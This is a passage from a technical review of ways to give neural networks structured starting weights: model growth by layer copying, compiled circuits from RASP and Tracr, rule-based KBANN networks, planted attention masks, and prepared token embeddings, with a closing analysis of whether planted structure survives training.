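| 1B, MIDAS | 2.009 | 11.7 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| 2B, ordinary | 1.926 | 15.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 |
| 2B, MIDAS | 1.929 | 15.7 | 40.2 | 38.2 |
| 8B, ordinary | 1.841 | 21.1 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| 8B, MIDAS | 1.844 | 21.8 | 40.0 | 43.1 |

The MIDAS models were slightly worse at predicting text but much better at maths word problems. Their factual recall changed little. The largest speed-ups, about 40%, were in the 1B and 2B models and came with a somewhat higher loss. Even with that speed-up, the 1B model scored 30.3 on the word problems. The 8B model trained 1.26 times as fast as usual.

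The difference also appeared in simpler tests. Saunshi and colleagues gave the models short lists of variable assignments, much like the LEGO task. After fine-tuning on 64 examples, the MIDAS model was over 20 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one. When they fine-tuned the 2B models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the MIDAS model scored 10.4% and the ordinary model scored 5.3%.

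The choice of layers to copy affects what the network learns. MIDAS copies the middle layers, while an older method, gradual stacking, copies the last ones and can follow the same training schedule. On the schedule used in the table, the 1B model trained with gradual stacking scored only 17.3 on word problems, below the ordinary model. This makes it less likely that the benefit of MIDAS comes from its schedule, which trains a shallow network first.

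Saunshi and colleagues explain the better reasoning of models trained with MIDAS by comparing them to looped models, which apply the same layers several times. This repetition suits problems such as following a chain of assignments. MIDAS copies from the middle because in ALBERT, a language model whose layers all share the same weights, the middle layers behave most alike, while the first and last behave differently. MIDAS doesn't force the copied blocks to stay similar, but their weights still resembled one another closely at the end of training. The experiments don't establish that this resemblance to looped models causes the better reasoning.

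Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, looked inside grown models for a more detailed explanation. The "curse of depth" means that later layers in ordinary transformers tend to contribute little to the output. The team trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 200 and 400 billion tokens. To measure each layer's contribution in the larger model, they trained a small readout to predict the final answer from that layer's output. On a variable-assignment task, the ordinary model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while the grown models' accuracy kept improving up to the last layer.

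The team then swapped two blocks of four layers in the middle of the network, which harmed the MIDAS model much less than the ordinary one. Swapping blocks of eight reduced the ordinary model to chance, while the MIDAS model stayed above it. Reversing the order of four layers harmed the MIDAS model more than the ordinary one, especially when the reversed layers spanned two blocks. The MIDAS model's blocks are thus partly interchangeable, but the order of the layers within them matters.

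Layers in the same position within their blocks also had similar roles. Attention contributed least in the first layer of a block and most in the last. Removing the second layer disrupted later computation the most, and the third directly used the output of almost all earlier layers. This cycle repeated every four layers, matching the size of the inserted blocks. In the ordinary model, the blocks' weights had almost no similarity to each other. In this case, a pattern introduced by copying lasted through long training runs on ordinary text and shaped the roles of the network's layers.

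Whether fuller use of depth explains the reasoning scores is less certain. On the simple reasoning tasks, the 1.7-billion-parameter MIDAS model scored 40.9 and the ordinary one 34.8. But a third model, whose deeper layers had their normalized inputs scaled down, scored 44.4 even though its later layers contributed less than those of the ordinary model. That model did worse than both on maths word problems. At 360 million parameters, MIDAS scored slightly below the ordinary model on the simple tasks, 28.2 against 30.1, and moved ahead only after extra training on mathematical text. LIDAS, a variant in which Kapl and colleagues copied the layers around the exact middle of the network, did better than MIDAS on the simple tasks at both sizes before the extra training.

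Growth can therefore change a network's internal organization as well as the compute needed to train it. The designer has only limited control over that organization. Kapl and colleagues chose the size of the repeated block and where to insert it, but training determined what the block's layers did.

### Does the small model's training count towards legal thresholds?

Some AI laws impose extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, so it matters whether the computing used to train the small model counts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once the cumulative computing used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ operations. According to the Act's preamble, this total includes all activities meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The preamble doesn't list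 enlarging a smaller model as an example, but training a small model in order to enlarge it fits the description. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts both the original training run and later changes that a developer makes to an earlier foundation model.

Whether to count the small model's training makes almost no difference for LongCat-Flash. The common estimate of training computation, 6 × active parameters × tokens, gives about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the 14-layer model accounts for well under 1% of that. It matters much more when the small model has trained for a long time. If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁴ operations before growth and the same number afterwards, the total is above the EU threshold although neither stage is. Counting only the second stage would let developers avoid the threshold by splitting up their training. Someone who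 grows a downloaded model may also be unable to calculate the total, because published weights don't always come with a record of the computation used to train them.

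## Can hand-written circuits be used as starting weights?

Model growth copies circuits that training has already produced. A designer can instead write a circuit by hand, deciding what each neuron or attention head should compute and working out the weights to do it. In the early 1990s, researchers turned logical rules into network weights and then trained the networks. Much later, others developed a programming language for transformers and a compiler that turns its programs into weights, though they wanted to study transformers rather than find better starting weights for training.

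### Logical rules as weights

In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1994) describe KBANN, a method that translates an expert's if-then rules into a network and then trains the network on examples. Each conclusion in the rules becomes a neuron. If P conditions must be true for the conclusion to hold, KBANN gives each of them a weight of ω. It gives any condition that must be false a weight of −ω, and it sets the neuron's bias to

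(P − ½) × ω.

The neuron subtracts the bias from its weighted sum and applies the logistic function, which turns the result into an activation between 0 and 1.

Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4. For the rule "A is true if B, C and D are true and E is false", the bias is then 2.5 × 4 = 10. When the rule applies, the weighted sum is 12, which exceeds the bias by 2, so the activation is 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. If D is false or E is true, the sum drops to 8 and the activation to 0.12. When any one of several conditions is enough for a conclusion, the bias is ω/2, so a single true condition activates the neuron.

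A network with only these connections could learn little beyond the rules. KBANN therefore adds inputs that the rules don't mention and the missing connections between neighbouring layers, with weights of zero. It then adds a tiny random number to every weight to break symmetry.

The planted rules caused one difficulty in training. The network's outputs started close to 0 or 1, even when they were wrong, and confident outputs are hard to correct under the usual squared error. If a is the output and d the right answer, the slope of the error with respect to the output neuron's input is

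(a − d) × a × (1 − a).

For an output of 0.99 where the right answer is 0, this is only about 0.01. Towell and Shavlik switched to cross-entropy, an error function whose slope is proportional to the output minus the right answer, so an output this far off leads to a large correction.

Their main test was to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA that come just before genes. The rules came from the biological literature and, by themselves, recognized none of the 53 promoters in a set of 106 sequences. After training on 80 sequences, the network had an error rate of 7.5% on new ones. KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's with very few training examples, and about four points lower with the most.

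On a second DNA task, with thousands of examples, KBANN again started about 20 points ahead but ended two points behind. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept the network from finding a very different and better solution.

They also tested whether the planted weights caused the benefit. A network with the same neurons and connections but random weights learned more slowly than KBANN and did worse on new promoter sequences, so the layout alone didn't explain the benefit. Another control, an ordinary network connected mainly to the inputs that the rules mention, had only part of KBANN's advantage.

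The rules could contain many errors and still help. KBANN outperformed an ordinary network even with one irrelevant condition added for every two real ones, but it did worse when 30% of the conditions were reversed.

There is less evidence on whether the planted rules survived training. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) translate trained networks back into rules, which requires each neuron to keep roughly its original meaning. They write that the meanings "usually are quite stable" in the networks they examined, but they give no measurements and cite earlier work suggesting that this may not hold in general.

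### A programming language for transformers

A transformer's attention heads can do things that KBANN's neurons can't, such as fetch a value from another position. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a language for writing programs within a transformer's limits. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

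Its elementwise operations, such as adding 1 to every number in a sequence, correspond to MLP layers. The operation "select" corresponds to an attention pattern. It compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition. "Aggregate" then averages the values at the marked positions, as an attention head does. For example, a program can reverse "hey" by selecting the mirror-image position for each letter and aggregating the letters found there, which gives "yeh".

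Weiss and colleagues' software calculates how many layers and heads a program needs. They also trained a transformer to imitate a program that counts how many different tokens occur equally often. They penalized differences between the network's attention and the program's, and the network reached 99.9% accuracy. Gradient descent can therefore reach a programmed solution, but here the program guided the training rather than supplying the starting weights.

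*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) goes further and compiles RASP programs into weights. The compiler first lists a program's operations and every value each can produce. It then builds an attention head or a small MLP for each operation, assigns these to layers and gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. The resulting network runs the program without training. The AI researcher Alex Ray has also proposed building transformers from programmed functions.

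### A circuit with two heads

An induction circuit, which copies whatever followed the current word last time, is a good example. It needs two heads in successive layers, and a RASP program for it takes four lines:

```
previous      = select(indices, indices - 1, ==)
previous_word = aggregate(previous, tokens)
match         = select(previous_word, tokens, ==)
prediction    = aggregate(match, tokens)
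```

"tokens" holds the words and "indices" holds their positions. In each "select", the first argument describes the positions to read from and the second describes the position that is reading. The table traces the program on the words "the cat saw the", assuming each position can read only itself and earlier ones.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | the | cat | saw | the |
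| Head 1 writes the previous word | none | the | cat | saw |
| Head 2 writes the prediction | none | none | none | cat |

At position 3, the second head attends to the position whose previous word was "the". This is position 1, so the head copies the word there, "cat".

In compiled weights, every position and every word has its own dimension. For the first head, W_Q W_K^T has a large entry where each position's row meets the previous position's column. Position 3 therefore has a high attention score for position 2 and a score of zero for every other position. The head's W_V W_proj copies the previous word into a second set of dimensions reserved for previous words.

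The second head's W_Q W_K^T matches "current word is *the*" with "previous word is *the*", and likewise for every other word. The head's W_V W_proj copies the word at the matching position into a third set of dimensions, where the final matrix can use it to make the prediction.

Softmax always distributes all of a head's attention, even when no position matches. Tracr therefore puts a special token at the start of every sequence and gives it half the score of a match, so the head attends to it only when no other position matches. Tracr also lets a head copy words only if the head never selects more than one position. The compiled circuit would therefore need inputs in which the current word has occurred at most once before.

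### Why compiled weights are awkward to train

Tracr makes attention almost all-or-nothing by multiplying the scores by 100. A match then scores 100, the start token 50 and everything else 0, so the start token gets about e⁻⁵⁰, or 2 × 10⁻²², of the attention. If p is a position's share of the attention, the slope of p with respect to that position's score is p(1 − p). The matching position's p is so close to 1 that this slope is practically zero, so gradient descent can barely move the head's attention elsewhere. KBANN's confident outputs caused a similar problem, but changing the error function doesn't help here because the saturation is inside the network.

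A smaller multiplier would restore the slope but weaken the circuit. With a multiplier of 5 and 20 positions to choose from, the matching position would receive about 83% of the attention. With 1,000 positions it would receive only about 13%, because the small shares going to the other 999 add up.

The many zero weights are another obstacle. A spare neuron whose input and output weights are all zero never starts learning, just like an added layer whose gate and output weights both start at zero. Adding tiny random numbers, as KBANN does, would solve this but would not fix the saturated attention.

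Compiled circuits also need far more dimensions than trained ones. The induction circuit needs three dimensions for every token in the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require more than 150,000 dimensions. The smallest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about that size and a residual stream of only 768 dimensions. Trained networks fit many features into few dimensions through superposition. They store the features in overlapping directions, which works as long as few of them are active at once. Tracr instead reserves a variable's dimensions in every layer, even if only one layer uses the variable.

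Tracr's models also lack the normalization layers that most language models have, and these layers would rescale the compiled values. RASP can't express computations in which many components each make a word slightly more or less likely. Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a complete language model. A compiled circuit could at most supply part of one, and the rest would have to learn to work with it.

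### Making compiled models more like trained ones

Lindner and colleagues tried to compress compiled models through training. They froze the compiled weights and added a single trainable matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions when a layer writes to it and expands it again when a layer reads from it. They trained this matrix to make the compressed model match the original's output at every layer as well as its final output.

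For a program that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x, 14 dimensions shrank to six with essentially no loss of performance. With eight dimensions, the variables the calculation depends on mostly kept their own dimensions. The matrix discarded the dimensions for other letters and stored positions in overlapping directions, much as trained networks do.

The result for a sorting program was less reassuring. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The original stored each token's target position by activating one of several dimensions, while the compressed model appeared to store it as a single number. Training had apparently changed the representation even though the program's weights were frozen and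 the loss penalized such changes. There is even less reason to expect a hand-written representation to stay unchanged when all the weights can change and there is no such penalty.

Many different sets of weights can also implement the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first and two rely on counting. They compiled each program into a network and generated 100 variants of it with different architectures and weights, using a method that constrains the variants to keep the original algorithm. All 600 variants were at least 96% accurate.

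Sun and Toneva used these networks to test a method for detecting whether two models share an algorithm. The variants suggest that a designer who wants to initialize a network with a particular algorithm could look for a version that is easier to train than the compiler's, with its extreme weights. But nobody trained the variants on a new task, so it is unknown whether they would be better starting points.

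### Training from constructed weights

One very preliminary experiment used hand-built parameters as starting weights for a model trained on IsarStep, a dataset in which a model must supply a missing step in a mathematical proof. The researcher designed the parameters partly by reverse-engineering trained networks. The model's first answer was right 6.1 percentage points more often than with random starting weights, and the right answer was among its top ten 9.1 points more often. The model had 18% as many modules as a pretrained model and achieved most of its accuracy. These results suggest that hand-built parameters can provide some of the benefits of pretraining, but they don't show whether the planted operations still worked as designed after training.

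Another approach takes the starting weights from a mathematical proof. Enaieh and Fercoq (2026), in *Exploiting Subgradient Sparsity in Max-Plus Neural Networks*, studied networks in which some neurons output the largest or smallest of several sums,

max over j of (x_j + w_j),

where an ordinary neuron would add up products. A proof that such networks can approximate any reasonably smooth function builds the approximation from pyramids, each with its peak at a known data point. Enaieh and Fercoq's initialization does the same, centring each hidden neuron on a randomly chosen training example. It then gives that neuron an output weight of +k for the example's category and −k for the others. Before any training, the network therefore puts a new input in the same category as the nearest stored example.

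They compared this start with two kinds of random weights on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, using ten runs from each start. Every run from the constructed start ended with a lower loss, measured on the worst-classified training example, than any run from either random start. The starting point probably matters more than usual in these networks, because each training step changes at most one weight per category in each layer. But the constructed start also contains labelled training examples, unlike the random ones, so some advantage is unsurprising. The comparison doesn't show whether the neurons stayed centred on their original flowers.

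Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, did measure what remained after training. They planted attention patterns, which is less than a complete circuit, and chose tasks where the training data allow a simpler rule than the intended one. In the simplest, every input is 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the first two. Training leaves out all cases where both are −1. On the remaining cases,

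x₁ × x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1,

so a network can fit the training data perfectly by adding. On the missing case, the product is 1 but the sum gives −3.

The planted pattern specified which positions should interact in each head. Ma and colleagues built it into W_Q and W_K either by matrix decomposition or by gradient descent. Both methods come from Zheng and colleagues' work on vision transformers, and Lucey worked on both projects. As an alternative, Ma and colleagues added a grid of trainable numbers, called a mask, directly to the attention scores. The results table shows average accuracy over five seeds on cases missing from the training data. For multiplication, the networks trained on 3% of all pairs of three-digit numbers.

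| Start | Product of two inputs | Majority of three inputs | Sum of neighbouring triple products | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0% | 60.1% | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| Pattern in W_Q and W_K, by decomposition | 0% | 64.2% | 59.1% | 10.0% |
| Pattern in W_Q and W_K, by gradient descent | 0% | 70.0% | 0.2% | 9.7% |
| Pattern in a mask | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 77.5% |

On the two-input task, the query-key and mask versions matched the intended pattern about equally well at the start. Ma and colleagues then tracked how far each one moved using KL divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is 0 when they are identical. After ten passes through the data on this task, the query-key patterns had reached about 2.8, and the planted pattern had essentially gone. For comparison, the divergence is about 2.7 if a head starts with all its attention on one of 15 positions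 and ends up spreading it evenly. The mask's divergence was still close to zero after ten passes and ended at 0.05.

Planting in W_Q and W_K produced a large gain only on the triple products, where accuracy averaged 59.1% but varied greatly between seeds. After ten passes, the planted pattern had moved about half as far there as on the other tasks, and about a third as far as the version made by gradient descent. A pattern that lasts through early training may therefore influence the solution even if it fades later, though one task is too little evidence to establish this.

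The mask adds weights to the architecture, but its effect comes from their starting values. A mask of the same size that started at zero left accuracy on the two-input task at 0%. Ma and colleagues set the entries to +20 for positions that should interact and −20 for the rest. At +20, the slope for an entry contains a factor of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and at −20 the position's share of attention is already tiny. The mask therefore persists partly because it starts in the saturated region that makes compiled attention hard to train. Small slopes can't be the whole explanation, because the optimizer partly makes up for them by rescaling its steps. Still, when the entries started at ±5, accuracy on the missing two-input cases was again 0%.

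W_Q and W_K are easier to overwrite because they also have to represent whatever content the training examples require. In these tasks, adding fitted the training data as well as multiplying did, so training did not favor the planted pattern. The copying task in the Mamba experiment did reward the planted operation, and the layer kept and improved it. An induction circuit in a language model would probably be closer to the Mamba case, because ordinary text often repeats itself and language models learn induction heads anyway. It is uncertain whether the model would use the planted heads or develop its own in other layers.

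## What do prepared token embeddings change?

Prepared token embeddings specify only how a network receives its input and leave the rest to training, whereas a hand-written circuit specifies what the network computes. Embeddings are a natural place to add structure because each row of the embedding matrix belongs to a known token, such as "7", so a designer can decide in advance which tokens start out alike. Attention heads, by contrast, are interchangeable under ordinary random initialization. Every later layer reads from the residual stream, which starts with the embedding vectors.

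### Grokking, and why circles help

Modular addition shows the effect of embeddings especially clearly. *Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to add numbers modulo 113, using a quarter of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Such networks often memorize the training pairs early but fail on new ones until much later, when their accuracy suddenly jumps to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

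Some researchers attribute the delay to large starting weights, which keep training lazy at first. Xu and colleagues found that the delay persisted even after they had carefully tuned the scale of the weights. The way the input represented each number made a clear difference:

| Vector for each number | Learning on new pairs |
|---|---|
| One-hot: a single 1 in the number's own place | Long delay, then a jump |
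| Taken from an OpenAI text-embedding model | Long delay, then a jump |
| Binary digits | Steady progress |
| Positions on seven circles | Near-perfect as soon as the network fits the training pairs |

The OpenAI vectors contain general information about numbers, but that was not enough. Binary digits also stopped helping when the task was modular multiplication, so a good embedding has to suit the operation as well as the tokens.

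Circles suit modular addition because the network can add angles, as the Clock algorithm does. With modulus 8, for example, each number a is at the angle 45° × a, so 6 is at 270° and 5 is at 225°. Their angles add up to 495°, which is one full turn plus 135°, the position of 3. This matches the remainder when 6 + 5 = 11 is divided by 8. The method works for every pair because a full turn returns to the same point. With one-hot vectors, all numbers are equally far apart, so the input gives no indication that 6 + 5 and 7 + 4 have the same answer.

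### Taking the embeddings from a weaker model

Designers rarely know the right geometry for a task in advance. GrokTransfer, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, gets it from a small network:

1. Train a small network on the task until it has begun to generalize, and take its embedding matrix A. For modular addition, A had 113 rows of only four numbers each.
2. Draw a random matrix B with four rows and as many columns as the large network's embeddings need.
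3. Start the large network with the embeddings E = AB and train it, including A and B.

Multiplying by B stretches and tilts the small network's arrangement of the numbers but keeps its basic structure, so a circle in A becomes an ellipse in E. GrokTransfer therefore sets the initial relations between tokens, but the residual stream directions that represent them are random.

Xu and colleagues gave an eight-layer transformer embeddings from a small network that had reached only 30% accuracy on new pairs. The transformer generalized after about 1,000 passes through the data, compared with about 10,000 when trained from scratch. Training took 74 seconds, including 3 for the small network, compared with 393 from scratch. A two-layer transformer with prepared embeddings reached 95% accuracy on new pairs 46 passes after reaching 95% on the training pairs. With GrokFast, a rival method that amplifies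 part of the gradient, the gap was 1,119 passes.

GrokTransfer constrains the token embeddings as well as initializing them. As long as E remains the product AB, the token vectors can vary along only four directions, which might help by itself. A test with embeddings from different stages of the small network's training suggests that the embeddings' content matters too. The large network had the same constraint each time, but it generalized well and without much delay only with embeddings taken after the small network had begun to grok.

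Xu and colleagues also studied a simpler task with 80,000 inputs. The first two are each 1 or −1, the answer is their product, and the other inputs are faint noise. A network of 2,048 neurons fitted 400 training examples by the fifth pass but began to generalize only around the 80th. A network of three neurons can't exceed 75% accuracy, but its weights learn to pick out the two inputs that matter. Xu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a large network that receives its input through those weights gets almost every new case right after a single training step.

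The researchers tested GrokTransfer only on problems where grokking occurs. Their comparisons show faster generalization but don't establish that the embeddings caused the large network to learn a different algorithm.

### Do embeddings change how a model adds?

Ordinary addition provides better evidence about mechanism. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-2 models on sums of two numbers up to 260. In pretrained models, the vectors for numbers contain repeating patterns with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A pattern with period 10 places all numbers with the same last digit at the same point on a circle.

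After fine-tuning on addition, GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, combines two calculations. For 15 + 93, long-period patterns in the outputs of its attention and MLP layers favour numbers near 108, and short-period patterns favour numbers with the right last digit. When Zhou and colleagues removed the short-period patterns, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 27.1%. Removing the long-period patterns instead reduced it to 5.9%. When they trained the same architecture from random weights, the short-period patterns never appeared. That model reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

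GPT-2-small, which has 124 million weights, reached 53.95% accuracy on the same sums when trained from random weights. With pretrained number embeddings and random weights everywhere else, it reached 100% with all five seeds and learned much faster. The fully random network could have learned such embeddings during training, but training on addition alone didn't produce them.

This result is the strongest evidence that embeddings can steer a network towards a particular way of computing. However, Zhou and colleagues froze the embeddings, so it doesn't show that the patterns would survive if the embeddings were trained too. The researchers traced the mechanism in GPT-2-XL but inferred it in the small model from its accuracy and speed of learning.

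### Training nothing but the embeddings

A transformer can learn some tasks without any training of its attention or MLP layers. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) left these layers of a two-layer transformer at their random starting values and trained only the token and position embeddings and the final output matrix. At a width of 1,024, the network reached 100% accuracy on four tasks: modular addition, ten-digit addition, checking whether brackets balance, and finding the value that belongs to a given marker in a list.

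The trained embeddings for modular addition formed circles. The network scored 0.88 on a scale from 0 (the Pizza algorithm) to 1 (the Clock algorithm), so it was using something like the Clock. In the marker task, its attention resembled an induction circuit. No one had built either operation into the network. A wide random network seems to contain many weak computations, and the embeddings can send the input along directions where a useful one is already present.

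Training only the embeddings requires a wide network. At a width of 16, a random network with trained embeddings scored 1.3% on modular addition, while a fully trained network scored 97.2%. Embedding-only training also works poorly on tasks with many unrelated facts. When Zhong and Andreas gave narrower networks a table of random associations to memorize, fully trained networks memorized 80.5% of them and those with only trained embeddings memorized 4.5%. On simple children's stories, a random network of width 512 predicted text about as well as a fully trained one of width 32. The random network's sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

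Zhong and Andreas attribute these limits to the number of directions in activation space that a computation needs. When they trained random transformers to imitate other small networks, the error rose sharply as the imitated network's width increased from 12 to 32. Embeddings can therefore select a compact algorithm but can't supply the many separate operations that language requires.

### Language models with meaningless embeddings

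Language models can also learn to compensate for embeddings that contain no useful structure. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) drew each token in a standard font, resized the picture to a small square and compressed its pixels into a vector. The vectors clustered by token length, and nothing in this process placed words with related meanings close together. He kept the vectors frozen while training the rest of the model on about 9 billion tokens.

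A model with frozen token embeddings and an ordinary model, each with 0.5 billion weights, had nearly identical loss curves. Even embeddings made from random black-and-white pixels worked, although learning was 5 to 10 times slower. The later layers evidently learned what the words meant.

Bochkov also argued that frozen embeddings improve reasoning, because the frozen model scored 22.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and the ordinary one scored 11.4. Guessing among the four options would give 25, so neither score is evidence of reasoning. His larger follow-up, *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026), is evidence against his claim. He gave each of 49,152 tokens a fixed code of 16 binary digits and repeated it 128 times to fill the model's width. He then trained four models with variants of this code and one with ordinary embeddings, each on 100 billion tokens.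 All five had about 1.7 to 1.8 billion trainable weights.

On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the ordinary model scored 47.7% and the fixed-code models 42.3% to 44.5%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, the ordinary model scored 57.8% and the fixed-code models 51.4% to 53.3%. Each variant had only one run, but learned embeddings were better on most of the tasks where the models scored clearly above chance. The fixed-code models also kept a trainable output matrix with a separate vector for every token, so the results show only that a model can work without learned vectors at its input.

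An earlier paper on binary token codes, *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026), explains how the first trained layers can adapt to them. A weight matrix learns one response to each binary digit, and a token's initial response is the sum of the responses to its digits. Tokens that share digits therefore share parts of their response, so training can't adjust one token's input without affecting others. Later layers have to tell these tokens apart using non-linear operations and context.

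The contrast with GPT-2-small probably comes from the training data. Billions of words of text give later layers many chances to learn how tokens are related. The small model evidently didn't learn a pattern of period 10 from a few tens of thousands of sums, so starting with that pattern in its embeddings mattered much more.

### Starting a new language from an old model

Prepared embeddings are already used to adapt language models to new languages. A tokenizer made for English splits Hindi or French words into many short pieces. Replacing or extending the tokenizer introduces tokens the model was not trained on, and each needs a starting vector.

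WECHSEL, a method that Minixhofer, Paischer and Rekabsaz (2021) introduced in *WECHSEL*, keeps the inner weights of an English model and replaces its tokenizer. It uses word vectors that a bilingual dictionary has aligned across the two languages to find the ten English tokens most similar to each new one. If s_y is the similarity to English token y and e_y is that token's embedding, the new embedding is the weighted average

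e_new = Σ exp(s_y / 0.1) × e_y / Σ exp(s_y / 0.1).

A token with similarity 0.8 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with 0.7. The table gives average scores on two French language tasks for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, after different amounts of training on French text.

| Start | No French training | 25,000 steps | 250,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| English inner weights, WECHSEL embeddings | 82.6 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
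| English inner weights, random embeddings | 65.2 | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Everything random | 63.3 | 76.6 | 82.3 |

The prepared embeddings gave a 17-point advantage at the start and a 0.6-point advantage at the end. Part of the gap at 25,000 steps comes from the training schedule, because only the embeddings of the model in the second row had been trained by then. By the end, most of the advantage over entirely random starting weights came from the inner weights. Minixhofer and colleagues found the same pattern in German, where the gain from prepared embeddings shrank from 18 points to 0.7.

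*FOCUS* (2023) also averages similar known tokens, but it measures similarity in a separate set of word vectors and needs no bilingual dictionary. Recent work favours a simpler approach, which averages the embeddings of the pieces into which the old tokenizer would have split each new token. In *Beyond Initialization Loss*, Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) added 25,600 Hindi tokens to an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters and compared more than 20 ways to initialize them. The best methods used this kind of averaging. After 50 training steps, the loss was 2.81 with the plain average, 3.28 with their version of FOCUS, and 5.53 with the common default, which starts every new token near the average of the whole vocabulary.

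Averaging makes vectors shorter. For example, the average of two vectors of length 1 at right angles has length 0.71. Rescaling the input vectors to the usual length for Hindi tokens lowered the loss to 2.75. Rescaling the output vectors too raised the loss before training from 7.4 to 17.6, probably because longer output vectors exaggerate the model's predictions. Giving longer pieces more weight in the output vectors produced the best result, 2.72.

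The loss before training did not reliably predict which method would do best. FOCUS started with a lower loss than a method that copied from the five nearest tokens (7.5 against 8.1), but was slightly behind it after 50 steps. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend a short training trial before choosing a method.

With the best starting embeddings, the model needed 50 steps to reach a loss that took about 321 steps with the default. Its lead over the default on a Hindi knowledge test was 25 points after 500 steps and 6.4 after 3,500. After 7,000 steps it scored 63.8, about the same as the 63.6 scored by the original model without the new tokens. The lasting benefit was that the larger vocabulary needed 36% fewer tokens for the same Hindi text. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes doubling a vocabulary to about 125,000 tokens, using the plain average to set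 the new embeddings. The developers didn't try anything more elaborate because they expected no difference after training.

### What later layers can undo

Later layers can change almost anything an embedding specifies, as long as different tokens have different vectors. The network can learn to treat similar vectors differently or distant ones alike, as it must when the vectors encode only the shapes of letters. But if two tokens share a vector, no later layer can distinguish them by their content.

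Ordinary models routinely join the pieces of words that their tokenizer splits. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) traces the name "Layla", which one tokenizer splits into "L", "ay" and "la". The model joins the first two pieces in its first layer and has a representation of the whole name by the fifth. The paper's method turns such later-layer representations into starting embeddings for new tokens, so the model receives at the input a representation that it could already assemble itself.

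Prepared embeddings therefore determine which distinctions a network can easily use at the start of training. This can decide the outcome when the network wouldn't learn those distinctions from the training data, as with the sums in GPT-2-small. With enough text, the network usually learns them anyway, and the advantage shrinks. Initialization alone doesn't keep the geometry in place during training. That requires a further constraint, such as freezing the embeddings or adding a penalty that anchors chosen concepts.

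## Does planted structure survive training?

Gradient descent changes planted structure only where the loss has a slope that pushes on it. The easiest case to work out is a loss shaped like a bowl. Along any one of the bowl's main directions,

loss = ½ k (w − w*)²,

where w is the network's current position, w* is the position that fits the data best, and k measures how strongly the data constrain that direction. The slope is k(w − w*), so each small step covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to w*. Over many steps, this gives

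w(t) = w* + (w(0) − w*) e^(−kt),

where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For example, 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 give t = 50.

With k = 0.1, e⁻⁵ or about 0.7% of the initial difference remains at t = 50. With k = 0, the data don't affect the weights in that direction, so the whole difference remains. With k = 0 and weight decay of strength 0.01, which pulls the weights towards zero in every direction, e^(−0.5) or about 61% remains. The table extends these cases to a training run ten times as long and adds a direction in which the planted value is already the best one.

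| What the data favour | k | Weight decay | Planted value left at t = 50 | At t = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1 | None | 0.7% | Practically none |
| Nothing in particular | 0 | None | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing in particular | 0 | 0.01 | 61% | 0.7% |
| The planted value | 0.1 | 0.01 | 91% | 91% |

Planted structure therefore lasts if it helps the network fit the data or makes no difference to the fit, but weight decay gradually removes structure that doesn't help. After a short run, structure that makes no difference can look almost as durable as structure that helps.

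### What the bowl leaves out

The loss of a deep network has many low points rather than one, and k along one direction changes as the other weights change. Planted structure can determine which low point the network reaches, so w* may depend on the starting weights. Optimizers that rescale the step for each weight also move weakly constrained weights further than the formula predicts.

Even when a planted pattern neither helps nor hurts, training can erase it by changing the weights that hold it for other reasons. For instance, training soon erased the attention patterns that Ma and colleagues planted in W_Q and W_K, because fitting the data required other changes to those matrices. Training can strengthen a pattern that helps with the task, as the planted pattern did with copying in the single-layer Mamba test.

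In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function* (2020), Jesus, Antunes and colleagues drew a letter "a" in the weight matrix between two hidden layers by setting every weight outside the letter's shape to zero. They then trained the network to recognize handwritten symbols in 369 categories. With 512 neurons in each hidden layer, the letter was still clearly visible after 1,000 passes through the data. The network reached about the same loss with or without the letter.

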